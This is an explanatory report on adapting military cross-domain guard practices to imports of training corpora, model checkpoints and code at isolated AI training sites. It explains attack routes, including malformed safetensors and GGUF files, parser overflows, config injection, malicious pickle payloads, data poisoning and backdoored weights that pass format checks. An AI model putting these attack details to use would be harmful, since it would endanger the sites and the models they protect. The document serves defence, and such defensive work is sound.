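# Applying Cross-Domain Guard Practices to Imports of Training Data and Model Files

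## What guards do and what an AI training site imports

A cross-domain guard is a device that inspects data moving between two computer networks with different levels of trust and allows or blocks it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use guards to exchange information between classified networks and less protected ones. The guard is usually one part of a cross-domain solution, an assured system that controls data flow between security domains. A security domain is a set of systems under one security policy and one level of trust. The internet also counts as a security domain, even though nobody sets a policy for it. The less trusted domain in a transfer is called the low side and the more trusted domain is called the high side, so an import moves data from low to high.

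Some officials and security engineers now want to put the training of advanced AI models behind the same kind of boundary. A trained model is a set of files that a thief could copy, and a site without open connections to the outside gives the thief fewer ways to take them. Such sites are still mostly proposals. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that the US government's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. A separate draft standard, SL5, describes protection against the most capable state attackers.

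An isolated training site still needs to import text, images, software and often other people's models, all of which start on the low side. The site's owners cannot treat imports as a lesser problem than theft, because a bad import can be the first step in stealing a model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) lists, among the basic threats, an attacker who sends malicious software up to the high side to open a leak back down.

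### One message through a guard

A patrol ship on a coalition network (the low side) might report a suspicious vessel to a national headquarters on its own network (the high side). The ship sends a tactical report, a standard military message. *Request and Report Formats*, a US Army manual appendix that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps online, says a tactical report gives the enemy's activity, the type of ship or vehicle, the related unit, the location, and the speed and direction of movement. Several of the Army's reports follow the US Message Text Format, which separates fields with slashes. The ship's report is a few lines long.

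The transfer from ship to headquarters follows a flow, a defined route with a fixed source, destination, data type and set of checks. Products run the checks in different orders, so the sequence below is a composite.

The message arrives at a server on the low-side edge of the cross-domain solution. This server accepts traffic only from an allowlist of permitted sources. It then performs a protocol break by ending the network connection, extracting the payload (here, the message) and sending it on over a new connection. This stops attacks that depend on oddities in the original network traffic, because that traffic goes no further. Software from Isode, a military messaging vendor, also converts the message into XML, a text format with labelled fields, before it reaches the guard. Each XML file holds one military message, whichever protocol the sender used.

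The next step is format verification, which checks that a file conforms completely to a strict specification and rejects it if it does not. Engineers can write the specification in the Data Format Description Language (DFDL), an ISO standard whose main uses include cross-domain solutions. The Apache Software Foundation's *Data Format Description Language (DFDL) & the Apache Daffodil Project* (2025) gives a small example, the text `rlimit=5;rpngx=-7.1E8`. The specification sets the label before each value and the semicolon between the two fields. It requires the first value to be an integer and the second to be a floating-point number, and it can cap the integer at 100. A validating parser either converts the text into two named values of known type or reports a failure. For the ship's message, the same method would require speed to be a whole number below some ceiling, so 14 would pass, but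 1400 or a string of machine code would fail.

The guard now applies policy to the values. Under the Australian guidance, fixed-format messages should have a dedicated classification field, which the system compares with the classifications the destination is allowed to hold. That check matters most for exports. For imports, the larger concern is malicious content, and the traditional response is to scan each file for signs of known or suspected malicious content. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls for scanning but considers it less effective than transformation, which extracts the information from a file and rebuilds it in a simpler format that is easier to verify.

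Transformation is an old technique for messages. *Automatic information sanitizer* (Brown, Marso and Savage, 2002), a US patent application, describes a machine that does it without a human operator. Its example is an export, from high to low, but an import can use the same machinery. The software looks up the format of an incoming contact report, splits the report into fields and writes each one into an internal list of tags and values. It applies its rules to that list (the example drops the time of intercept) and checks the result against fixed release criteria. It then composes a new message from what is left, so the receiver gets the sender's remaining values in bytes that the guard wrote. The new message may be in binary even if the original was text.

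Many message formats have a free-text field, where the operator can write anything. This treatment is hard to apply to such text, and Brown and colleagues do not try to judge it. They write that automatic handling is most reliable where the system can eliminate the free-text fields.

The rebuilt message crosses a data diode, hardware that physically lets data flow in only one direction. A server on the far side opens its own connection to the headquarters network and delivers the message. The system logs every decision. It blocks by default, so nothing passes if a check fails or a component breaks.

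So the parts are an interface at each edge, a chain of checks between them, hardware that fixes the direction, and a record of what happened. *vCDS*, a 2021 paper by Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, with US Air Force authors, describes the guard itself more narrowly, as filters that modify or delete messages, verifiers that check data integrity, and isolation mechanisms that keep data separate. According to the Australian guidance, people sometimes use "guard" for the whole cross-domain solution, but a guard alone may lack some of the controls that a good solution needs.

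Before the flow goes live, it needs accreditation, which is a responsible authority's formal acceptance of the risk of operating a system or flow. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that acceptance of one cross-domain solution does not automatically extend to another, even where the two share components. A guard's good record with ship reports therefore does not justify using it for terabytes of web pages. Someone has to determine which of its checks still work on the new data.

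### How far the small-message picture holds

The obvious worry about AI imports rests on the premise that engineers built guards for low volumes of highly structured messages, and there is good evidence for it. GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a section of the New Zealand government's information security manual, states that gateways connecting highly classified systems to less classified or internet-connected ones generally handle only "highly-structured formal messaging traffic". The manual also forbids connecting a highly classified system directly to the internet, so agencies have to route the connection through a system of lesser classification.

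The Apache Software Foundation lists several military message formats among the data that DFDL describes well. It says version 1.0 of the language was not originally meant for office documents and PDFs, images, video, audio, zip archives, or "object graphs dumped from memory". Some AI model files are very close to the last of these. According to *Apache Daffodil for Network Traffic Validation*, designers of military vehicles traditionally used compact protocols that allowed validation in real time, but traffic has since become more complex.

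Radiant Mercury is a guard that the US Navy manages for itself and other agencies. The Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) puts it at more than 420 sites. It processed formatted data automatically but needed "a reliable human reviewer" for nonstandard messages and loosely formatted files. Human review is a fallback for small quantities. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that people are bad at spotting hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as the data gets longer or arrives more often.

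Guards now handle more than the short messages of their early history. The Australian guidance lists typical cases that include fixed-format messages between government and military systems, business files moving into or out of isolated systems, and bulk operational data that a classified network takes in from a sensitive one. It also mentions specialised solutions for database replication and streaming video.

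The "low-volume" half of the premise is weak even as history. Brown and colleagues wanted to automate review because there were too many messages, though small ones, for people to check by hand. Whether guards can cope with very large flows is less settled. Daughety and colleagues claim that funnelling big data across classification boundaries degrades performance "to the point of ineffectiveness", but they make the claim to motivate their own design, so it is better read as informed opinion than as a measurement.

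The "structured" half is better supported, and it matters more. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that more complex data is harder to verify with confidence and carries a higher risk of importing malware, so it recommends restricting the number of data types that a solution accepts. Bulk operational data from a sensitive network also has an advantage over web text, because some organisation controls the source.

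Direction also differs, since the first guards were built to stop secrets from leaving classified systems and import checks came later. The Australian guidance still describes a guard as a filtering proxy that typically works on data due for release. The premise therefore fits the origins of guards better than the full range of what they do today. For an AI site, the imports' lack of structure looks like a bigger obstacle than their size.

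### What a training site brings in

Five kinds of import cover most of what a training site needs. A training corpus is the text, images, audio, video or code on which a model is trained. A checkpoint is one or more files holding a model's parameters and sometimes its training state. Source code and packages are the programs that run the training and the libraries they depend on. A compiled kernel is machine code for a computation that runs on an AI accelerator, the specialised chip that does most of the arithmetic. A container image is a packaged file system holding a program and its dependencies, ready to run.

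The table gives one real example of each. The sizes are approximate and shift with every release.

| Import | Example | Size and number of files | How often it changes | Data or code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | FineWeb, filtered web text from the company Hugging Face | 44 TB at its 2024 release, in roughly 20,000 files | New raw web crawls appear about monthly | Data |
| Checkpoint | Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in January 2026, with about one trillion parameters | About 0.6 TB, in some 60 large files and a few small ones | New versions every few months | Mostly data, with some code |
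| Source code and packages | PyTorch, the main library for training models, built for Linux and NVIDIA chips | Just under 1 GB, in thousands of files | Every two or three months; a site's own code may change daily | Code |
| Compiled kernel | FlashAttention, a fast routine for one step of a language model | A few hundred MB, nearly all in one library file | Several times a year, with separate builds for different PyTorch versions | Code |
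| Container image | NVIDIA's ready-made PyTorch image | About 10 GB compressed, in several dozen layers | About monthly | Both |

Only a small part of each record in the FineWeb corpus resembles the structured fields of a military message. A guard could check the web address, date, language and number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) much as it checks a ship's speed. The rest of the record, which makes up nearly all of its bytes, is the free text of the page. The message guard's simplest option was to delete the free-text field, but doing so here would remove the data that the site wants.

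Human review isn't workable either. FineWeb held about 15 trillion tokens at release, or roughly 11 trillion English words. One person reading 250 words a minute around the clock would need more than 80,000 years to read it. FineWeb contains only text, but training also uses video, audio and PDF files, as Guo and Tomlinson point out, and each of these is far harder to specify than a line of fields separated by slashes.

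A checkpoint with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Kimi K2.5, a model of that size, stores most of its parameters in 4 bits. These take up 0.5 terabytes, and the higher-precision parts bring the total to about 0.6 terabytes, as much data as 300 million two-kilobyte messages. A checkpoint saved during training can be larger because it may also include data from the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two extra numbers for each parameter. At 32 bits each, these add 8 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model.

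Nearly all of this is numbers in a plain layout, which is about as regular as data can be. But the Kimi K2.5 delivery also includes a few small Python files, which standard loading software will run if the user allows it. A site that treats the whole checkpoint as data would miss them. Training corpora can contain code too. A set of programming exercises for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) may include programs and tests that the site runs thousands of times during training.

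The code imports (the PyTorch package, the kernel library and the container image) total roughly 11 gigabytes, about 0.025% of the size of FineWeb, though they change more often than a large corpus has to. Because the code is so small, a site could spend far more effort per byte on it than on text. That extra effort matters because a single bad library file can give an attacker control of a machine on the high side.

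### Three harms an import can do

An import can exploit bugs in the program that reads it. If a file's stated length is a hundred bytes but it holds ten thousand, a program that doesn't check the length may overwrite its own memory and give the attacker control. Format verification and transformation came about largely to deal with such attacks. The program that reads a short message is small, but a training site has many more programs at risk, including decoders for each image and video format, a PDF reader, and libraries that unpack archives or load checkpoints.

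An import can also run as code without exploiting a bug. Packages, kernels and container images are imported to be run, so the site has to check that the code is what it meant to bring in. Checking only whether the file contains code is useless. Checkpoints are saved by serialization, which turns objects in memory into bytes for storage. In some formats the reverse step, deserialization, follows instructions inside the file, so loading a model can start a program.

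Finally, an import can change what a model learns. The main case is data poisoning, in which an attacker places examples in a training corpus to make the trained model behave as the attacker wishes. An imported checkpoint can do similar damage if the site trains it further or uses it to write or grade examples for another model. Both attacks can work through well-formed files that execute no code.

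This last problem also exists in a mild form for message guards, which mostly don't address it. If the patrol ship's crew reported a vessel that did not exist, with a plausible position and a speed of 14, every check along the route would pass the report. The safeguard is an officer at headquarters, who can compare the report with others and decide not to believe it. A training corpus has billions of pages, and nobody reviews each one this way.

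Each guard practice in the following sections is judged by which of these harms it stops, and for which imports. A single control's effect can vary sharply across harms and imports. For example, a data diode makes it much harder for malicious code on the high side to send information back to its author, but it does not stop a poisoned web page, which travels in the permitted direction.

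## Format verification: checking that a file is only what it claims to be

Format verification rejects any file that departs from a strict specification. It mainly protects against files that exploit bugs in the programs that read them. Several weaker checks have similar names, and GCSB's *Content Filtering*, another section of the New Zealand manual, lists them separately. A file extension check looks only at the file's name, so an attacker can defeat it by renaming the file. A data type check reads the file's header to identify its type. Many formats open with a fixed signature (`%PDF` for a PDF), but an attacker can put the right signature in front of anything. Format verification combines two stronger checks from the manual's list, which test the file's structure and whether the value in each field falls within a permitted range.

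An antivirus scanner blocks content that matches some description it has and lets the rest through. GCSB, by contrast, treats validation as an allowlist that blocks all content except what the specification explicitly permits, and makes it mandatory for systems classified Confidential or higher. A verifier can therefore stop an attack that nobody has seen before, provided the attack needs a malformed file. But it will pass a well-formed malicious file, which a scanner might catch. The manual recommends using both.

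### The SafeDocs argument

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran Safe Documents (SafeDocs), a research programme on software that reads untrusted files. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, Bratus draws lessons from it for designers of military sensor systems.

Bratus starts with how a program turns incoming bytes back into usable objects. The program usually relies on relationships between those objects. For example, an object inside another should be no longer than the one containing it. A program that doesn't check this can overwrite its own memory, just as it can with a false file length. The remedy is a machine-readable model of the format that includes every such relationship, down to individual bits and bytes. Lengths, type codes and other metadata need the same treatment as the main content, because some program will eventually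 act on them.

Software should then generate the parser from this model. Programmers who write parsers by hand forget checks, and two teams working from the same specification may interpret the same file differently. Bratus also wants all checks to finish before the application uses any data. Format specifications often put field sizes and types in tables but describe the relationships between fields in English. Developers tend to generate code from the tables and leave the relationships to the application, which by then is already using the data.

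The parser should also reject any file that deviates from the specification, without trying to repair it. Bratus especially criticizes software that searches a complex message for known bad bytes and changes them, because a message's validity usually depends on the whole message. Attackers have bypassed such repairs and even used them to turn harmless input into malicious input.

Well-known flaws such as Heartbleed, which let attackers read the memory of web servers, support this argument. But Bratus gives no figures for how many flaws a generated parser avoids. Also, if the model of a format is wrong, every parser generated from it will be wrong in the same way.

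Strict format checks reject legitimate files that break the rules. SafeDocs built tools to study the unofficial variants that develop around open formats, and its resources include about eight million real-world PDFs. A site can discard some malformed documents from a training corpus of billions with little effect, but rejecting one weight file from a checkpoint leaves a model that doesn't work.

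### Safetensors, the favourable case

The Safetensors format stores a model's parameters as tensors (arrays of numbers). Hugging Face designed it to replace formats based on pickle, a Python storage method that can run code when a program loads a file. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), Safetensors is now the default format on the company's model-sharing site. The project moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and the format did not change.

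The specification, in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, is short. The first 8 bytes of the file hold a whole number, N. The next N bytes are a header in JSON, a common text format for labelled data, which gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is the data buffer, which contains the numbers themselves. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 tensor named `w`, in a 16-bit number type called BF16, the header is:

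```
{"w":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[4096,4096],"data_offsets":[0,33554432]}}
```

The two offsets are the tensor's start and end positions in the buffer. This header is 70 characters long, and the standard software pads it with spaces to a multiple of eight, so N is 72. A guard can then calculate how long the file should be. The tensor has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 values of two bytes each, so it must occupy 33,554,432 bytes. The whole file must be 8 + 72 + 33,554,432 = 33,554,512 bytes long, and the guard rejects it if it is any other length.

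The table lists the checks a guard would make and compares them with the specification and the reference parser, Hugging Face's own code for reading the format. The parser code is from *safetensors/tensor.rs*, as shown on docs.rs.

| Check | Value in the example | Specification | Reference parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header is no longer than 100,000,000 bytes and fits inside the file | 72 bytes | Gives the limit | Enforces it |
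| Header begins with `{` | It does | Requires it | Does not enforce it |
| No key appears twice | One tensor, `w` | Requires it | Relies on its JSON library |
| Number type is on a fixed list | BF16 | Gives no full list | Accepts 20 types |
| First tensor starts at 0, and each later one starts where the previous one ended | Starts at 0 | Forbids holes | Enforces it |
| Shape times number size equals the distance between the offsets | 33,554,432 bytes | Implies it | Enforces it |
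| Last tensor ends where the file ends | Byte 33,554,512 | Requires it | Enforces it |
| Every value is an ordinary finite number | Unknown without reading the data | Makes no such rule | Does not check |

A parser should check for overflow when it multiplies a tensor's dimensions to count its values. A tensor with a shape of 4,294,967,296 by 4,294,967,296 would have 2^64 values, which is too many for a 64-bit counter. The count would wrap round to zero, so a parser without this check would accept the tensor with no data behind it. The reference parser uses multiplication that reports an error when the result is too large.

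In other places the reference parser is looser than a guard should be. Its check for the opening `{` is commented out, and it does not reject unknown fields in a tensor's entry. Both the specification and the code also allow an entry called `__metadata__`, which can hold any text up to the header limit. A guard could restrict it to a few known keys with short values. These stricter checks are not difficult to write, because the format is so small. Hugging Face puts its library at about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format that some models use.

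### What the safetensors audit found

Some of the current rules came from an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high, from two person-weeks of work. EleutherAI, which co-commissioned the audit, stresses in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

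Dahlgren and colleagues found that the library never checked whether the last tensor ended at the end of the file. An attacker could therefore append other data to a valid file to create a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. They built four, which doubled as a PDF, a ZIP archive and files in two other machine learning formats. Two programs could load one such file as different models, so a site might test a harmless model and then use a harmful one.

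Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings, and the parser now rejects leftover bytes. The exception concerned tensors with no values, which Hugging Face banned and then had to allow again because PyTorch and other libraries produce them. A format's owner can reject every deviation from the specification only if the specification matches what legitimate software writes.

The auditors noted that JSON parsers handle duplicate keys differently, and the fix was better documentation. The reference implementation rejected a header that listed the same name twice, while Python's built-in parser keeps the last entry and a popular Go parser keeps the first. A guard should therefore reject duplicates itself, so that the result doesn't depend on which parser the high side uses.

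Dahlgren and colleagues also recommended replacing the JSON header with a binary one, so that a tool could generate parsers from a complete specification, much as Bratus proposes. They wanted the file to start with a signature and a version number. The current format has none of these. It still begins with the header's length, and an attacker can choose a length whose bytes match another format's signature. For example, the four-byte signature of a ZIP archive followed by four zero bytes reads as a length of 67,324,752, which is under the limit of 100 million. A guard can prevent this by reducing the limit. A tensor's entry takes roughly 100 bytes, so a file with 10,000 tensors needs a header of only about 1 MB.

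Recognising a safetensors file is much easier than verifying one. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, classified a file as safetensors if its first eight bytes gave a length and that many bytes of well-formed JSON followed. This rule suited their goal of tracking how fast developers adopted the format, but it would accept a file with anything after the header.

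A strict guard also protects weaker parsers on the high side. An unconfirmed report on Hugging Face's site, *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC*, describes a 75-byte file aimed at a third-party parser. The file's header lists a tensor of one million four-byte values but gives offsets only four bytes apart. According to the report, one of the parser's functions never checks the tensor's size against its offsets, so a program that uses it can read past the end of the data. A strict guard would calculate that the tensor needs 4,000,000 bytes, find that the offsets span only 4, and reject the file.

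Format verification is practical even for very large models. To verify the structure of Kimi K2.5's weights, a guard has to read about 60 headers and compare them with the file lengths, without reading the 0.6 terabytes of numbers. Of all the checks a message guard makes, this one probably transfers best to an AI site. The main upkeep will be adding new number types, since Hugging Face plans to support more compressed ones. Because the file has no version number, these will appear as unfamiliar type names, and the guard should reject them until someone has added their sizes to its specification.

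### GGUF and its parser flaws

GGUF is the format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. As professor-moody's *GGUF Format* explains, each file opens with a 24-byte header containing the signature `GGUF`, a version number, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. The metadata entries follow, then a description of each tensor, some padding and the tensor data. Safetensors has no signature or version number.

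The format is harder to verify in other respects. According to documentation on Mintlify, its designers wanted a single file to contain everything a program needs to load the model, and they wanted to be able to add new metadata without breaking older readers. A strict verifier needs a closed list of permitted entries, so a site would have to write its own. The size calculation is also more complicated, because the verifier needs the block size of every type it accepts. In one common compressed type, for example, each block of 32 parameters takes 18 bytes, so a 4,096 by 4,096 tensor occupies 9,437,184 bytes.

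The llama.cpp developers wrote their parser by hand in C++, which does not stop a program from writing outside its own memory. In July 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) recorded an integer overflow in the function that reads GGUF files and rated its severity 8.9 out of 10. The developers' fix missed some places, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a way around it in the same source file. An overflow makes the program reserve too little memory and then write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of that memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) dates the entry to 12 March 2026.

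Six days later the project published an advisory, ggml-org's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026), about another function. For certain tensor dimensions, this function calculated a size of 4 MB when the true size was in the exabytes (millions of terabytes). In May, Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) listed several more flaws. One concerned the alignment value, which determines the padding between tensors and is normally 32. The parser checked that the value was a nonzero power of two but set no upper limit, so a value of 2,147,483,648 caused another overflow.

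These are the failures that Bratus describes. In each, the parser skipped a check on a number or did it incorrectly, and the 2025 case shows that programmers can miss such a check even when they are looking for it. A guard could block the alignment attack by accepting only the value 32, and could block the attack through tensor dimensions by using the same careful multiplication that safetensors needs. But the guard must use its own verifier. If it inspected GGUF files with llama.cpp's parser, it would have the same flaws, and the attacker would gain control of the guard.

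A training site may not need GGUF, since people mostly use it to run finished models. Leaving it off the list of permitted formats would be simpler than verifying GGUF files.

### Corpus containers

Training corpora usually arrive in container formats, which have a simple structure of their own but can hold almost anything.

Parquet, the format in which Hugging Face distributes FineWeb, stores a table column by column. The file begins and ends with the signature `PAR1`. A footer near the end gives the name and type of each column, the number of rows and the position of each data block. A guard can check that every block lies inside the file and that the row counts agree. To read the values, it has to decompress and decode the blocks, which takes far more code than parsing a safetensors header.

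WARC is the standard format for raw web crawls. Each record has a few header lines, including a content length, followed by that many bytes. Those bytes are usually a web server's complete response, which has its own headers and may contain an HTML page, an image or a PDF. A guard can easily check that the content length is correct. But whoever runs the website chose nearly everything inside the record, and the WARC format has no rules for that content that a verifier could check.

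A tar archive gives each file inside it a 512-byte header with a name, a size and a checksum. The file's contents follow, padded with zeros to a multiple of 512 bytes, so a 1,000-byte image takes up 512 + 1,024 = 1,536 bytes. A name containing `../`, or a link to another location, can make a careless program write a file outside its intended folder. Some versions of tar also allow an extra header that overrides the size in the ordinary one. If one program uses the extra header and another ignores it, they will look for the next file in different places. A strict specification can forbid all of these features, because a corpus of images or text needs none of them.

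GCSB's rule for archives and containers is to extract the contents and test each extracted file like any other. The guard should limit the processing time, memory and disk space this uses. A gzip file can expand about a thousandfold, so one gigabyte of malicious input could fill a terabyte of disk. The guard should block anything it can't inspect.

This rule transfers to an AI site, but it multiplies the work because the guard needs a strict specification for every format that may appear inside a container. Image, video and PDF formats are all much more complex than the containers. For plain text, a guard can require valid character encoding, a maximum length and no control characters, but it can't specify anything more because any sentence is acceptable text. A site can reduce the work by importing extracted text, as in FineWeb, instead of raw WARC files. Web pages are then parsed on the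 low side, where a compromised parser does less damage, although the attacker's text still comes through.

### An open-weight release, file by file

A typical model release on Hugging Face contains weights, an index, a configuration file, a tokenizer, a chat template and sometimes Python code. As described above, format verification establishes whether the weight files are laid out correctly, but it is progressively less useful for some of the other files.

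Large models spread their tensors over many weight files, and a JSON index lists which file holds each tensor. PT Security's *PT-2026-64045 · Hugging Face · Diffusers* (2026) describes a medium-severity flaw in how Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, read this index. An attacker could use `../` or a full path in place of a plain file name and make the library load safetensors files from elsewhere on the machine. A guard can prevent this by requiring every file name in the index to follow a simple pattern without slashes and to appear in the delivery's manifest, a list of its files with their sizes and hashes. It can also confirm that each tensor is in the listed file. The guard can verify the index completely because everything in it refers to something the guard can look up.

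The configuration file, `config.json`, gives the model's architecture, such as the size of its vocabulary and the width of its layers. Ordinary JSON validation is not enough. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains how a single extra field could make Transformers, the standard library for loading such models, download and run a stranger's Python code. The library copied every field in the file onto an internal object. The extra field, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the routine for a step of the model's computation. If its value had the form `owner/repo`, the library treated it as the address of a package to fetch.

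The attack worked on versions from 4.56.0 until the fix in 5.3.0, released in March 2026, if the user had also installed the optional `kernels` package. It bypassed the setting meant to stop a model from running its own code. On an isolated site the download would normally fail, but an attacker might have placed the package in the site's internal copy of public software.

The malicious file was valid JSON, but an allowlist of field names and permitted values would have stopped it. According to Pluto Security, Transformers removes the field the attack used whenever it saves a configuration, so an allowlist based on files saved by the library would not have included it. A guard can also compare the configuration with the weights. If the file gives a vocabulary of 32,000 entries and a width of 128, the table of word vectors should measure 32,000 by 128, which is 8,192,000 bytes at two bytes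 per value. Together, these checks catch many of the problems a configuration file can have, but someone has to maintain a separate allowlist for each model architecture.

The tokenizer file maps word fragments to the numbers the model takes as input. A guard can check that no two fragments share a number and that every number is within the vocabulary, but these checks don't show whether the mapping is correct. If an attacker swapped the numbers for "increase" and "decrease", the file would still be valid, but the model would mistake each word for the other in its input and swap them in its answers.

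A chat template is a short program that arranges a conversation into the text the model expects. It is usually written in a template language called Jinja, which has conditions and loops. A verifier can confirm that the program is well formed and uses only permitted commands, but this gives little assurance, because ordinary conditions are enough to insert a hidden instruction whenever a certain word appears in the user's message. However, templates are short enough for a person to read, and a site that will only train the model further can often discard the template and write its own.

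Format verification can show little more about a file of Python modelling code than that it contains Python. GCSB's manual requires classified systems to block all executables and active content, and a guard could apply that rule to model deliveries by removing the Python files. Leaving the files in place and relying on the loading software to ignore them is risky. In July 2026 the security firm Zafran published three high-severity flaws in Diffusers that let a crafted model release run code despite the setting meant to prevent it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. If a model needs its Python files, the site should import them separately and treat them like any other imported program.

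### What a valid weight file can still contain

Hugging Face's comparison of formats calls a format "safe" if someone can use a randomly downloaded file and expect it not to run arbitrary code. This definition covers loading a model but not what the model does afterwards. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. An attacker can train a backdoor into the parameter values without changing any name, type, shape or offset, so the guard passes the file. The 4,096 by 4,096 tensor, for example, still occupies 33,554,432 bytes.

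Checking the range of the values adds little. In BF16, all but 256 of the 65,536 possible two-byte patterns are ordinary finite numbers. The guard could reject the other 256, which represent infinities and invalid results, and set a maximum for the rest. Both would be sensible tests for a damaged file. A range check can also catch a false ship report that gives a speed of 1,400 knots, but a parameter of 0.013 could belong to a clean or a backdoored model. Backdoored weights can easily pass these tests because they come from the same kind of training as clean weights and can have values of the same size.

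## Scanning checkpoints that can contain code

Many older PyTorch checkpoints, and some new ones, are pickle files. Unlike safetensors, pickle stores an object as a program that rebuilds it, and loading the file runs the program. A guard therefore has to determine what the program will do before letting the file through, which is much harder than checking a file's layout.

### A pickle file is a program

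Python loads a pickle file by running its instructions on a small interpreter called the pickle machine. The machine keeps its working values on a stack, adding and removing them only at the top, and keeps values it will reuse in a numbered store called the memo. It executes the instructions in order, without loops or branches, then returns the top value on the stack as the loaded object.

Casey and colleagues show the opening instructions of a harmless pickle file. The file holds a small neural network of class `MyNN`, which the programmer defined in the module `utils` (a file of Python code). The table covers such a file through to its end but omits the memo.

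| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, top on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Two text instructions | Adds the names of the module and the class | `"utils"`, `"MyNN"` |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Removes both names and imports the class they refer to | class `MyNN` |
| EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty list of arguments | class `MyNN`, `()` |
| NEWOBJ | Removes both and creates an object of the class | `MyNN` object |
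| EMPTY_DICT and those after it | Builds a table of the object's settings and parameters | `MyNN` object, table |
| BUILD | Removes the table and copies its contents into the object | `MyNN` object |
| STOP | Returns the object | |

Some objects are harder to rebuild, so the format also has an instruction, REDUCE, that calls a function. A class can define a `__reduce__` method that supplies a function and its arguments. Python writes both into the file when saving the object and calls the function when loading it. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor class whose function reads the weights from another file. PyTorch rebuilds its own tensors with calls of this kind.

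Nothing in the format limits which functions a file may import. Casey and colleagues also print a malicious version of the `MyNN` file, with a few extra instructions at the front. These import `exec`, the Python function that runs text as code, and use it to delete every file on the machine. Because the instructions for `MyNN` come afterwards, an attacker who chose a less noticeable command could leave the user with a working model and no sign of trouble.

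Format verification can't distinguish the malicious file from the benign one, because both are well formed and the malicious file uses only the kinds of instructions that benign checkpoints need. A verifier that banned all function calls would reject ordinary PyTorch tensors.

Pickle also has no official specification to verify against. Python comes with two programs that load pickle files and a disassembler that lists a file's instructions without running them. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) generated random pickle programs, ran each one through all three, and found 14 kinds of disagreement. In four of these, the disassembler stopped with an error on a file that at least one loader accepted. The public scanners that Applegate and Kellas know of all use the disassembler, so an attacker could write a file that makes the scanner fail but still loads normally. Researchers have already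 found malicious models on Hugging Face that exploit this gap. Python's developers have fixed some of the disagreements, but they are quick to find, since the tests found 13 of the 14 within six minutes on an ordinary computer.

### Judging the functions a file calls

Almost any harmful pickle file needs access to a function or object that can do damage, so most defences check what the file imports. Three scanners do this without running the file. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, uses the simplest method, a list of forbidden functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines a forbidden list with a permitted one. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, permits very few imports by default and flags the rest.

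A list of forbidden functions works only if it includes every dangerous one. Kellas and colleagues gave ModelScan 84 malicious files and it missed nine, five of them because they used functions that weren't on its list. The list also produces false alarms, since attackers and honest programmers use some of the same functions, such as `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name. Many image-recognition models from the YOLO family can't be loaded without it. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) took a sample of recent popular models and inspected all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. All 21 were harmless, and most were YOLO models.

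Other scanners track what a file does, or would do, when loaded. ModelTracer loads the file and watches the requests it makes to the operating system, so an attack must start before ModelTracer can detect it. It missed 40 of the same 84 files because it checked for only a few kinds of request and ignored file reads and writes. DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, simulates the pickle machine without carrying out the dangerous steps.

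A restricted loader instead refuses any import that isn't on a permitted list. The best known is PyTorch's weights-only loader, which has been the default since version 2.6. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025), it accepts only tensors and simple values such as numbers and text. The file can't supply the model's architecture, so the user needs separate code to define it and has to trust whoever wrote that code.

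An important advantage of restricted loaders for a guard is that the same program checks and loads the file. A scanner only checks the file, and the program that later loads it may interpret the contents differently. The guard loses this advantage if it test-loads the file and then forwards the original to the high side, where someone opens it with an ordinary loader.

### PickleBall: a permitted list for each library

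PyTorch's list of permitted functions suits plain PyTorch models. Libraries that define their own model classes need functions that aren't on it, and some turn off the weights-only loader so their models will load. Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, generates a separate list for each library from the library's source code.

PickleBall starts with the class of model that the user expects to load. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and examines the types of the function's arguments. Otherwise it permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this until it finds no new classes, then produces a list of permitted imports and a list of permitted calls. Across 16 libraries, it allowed between 767 and 1,816 imports but only 61 to 64 calls, few enough for a person to review.

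Python programs can add attributes while they run, so an analysis of source code will miss some. If a file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall replaces it with a dummy object and raises an error only if something later tries to use that object. This allowed most of the models from flair, a language-processing library, to load, because the missing imports were for leftover training records not needed for loading.

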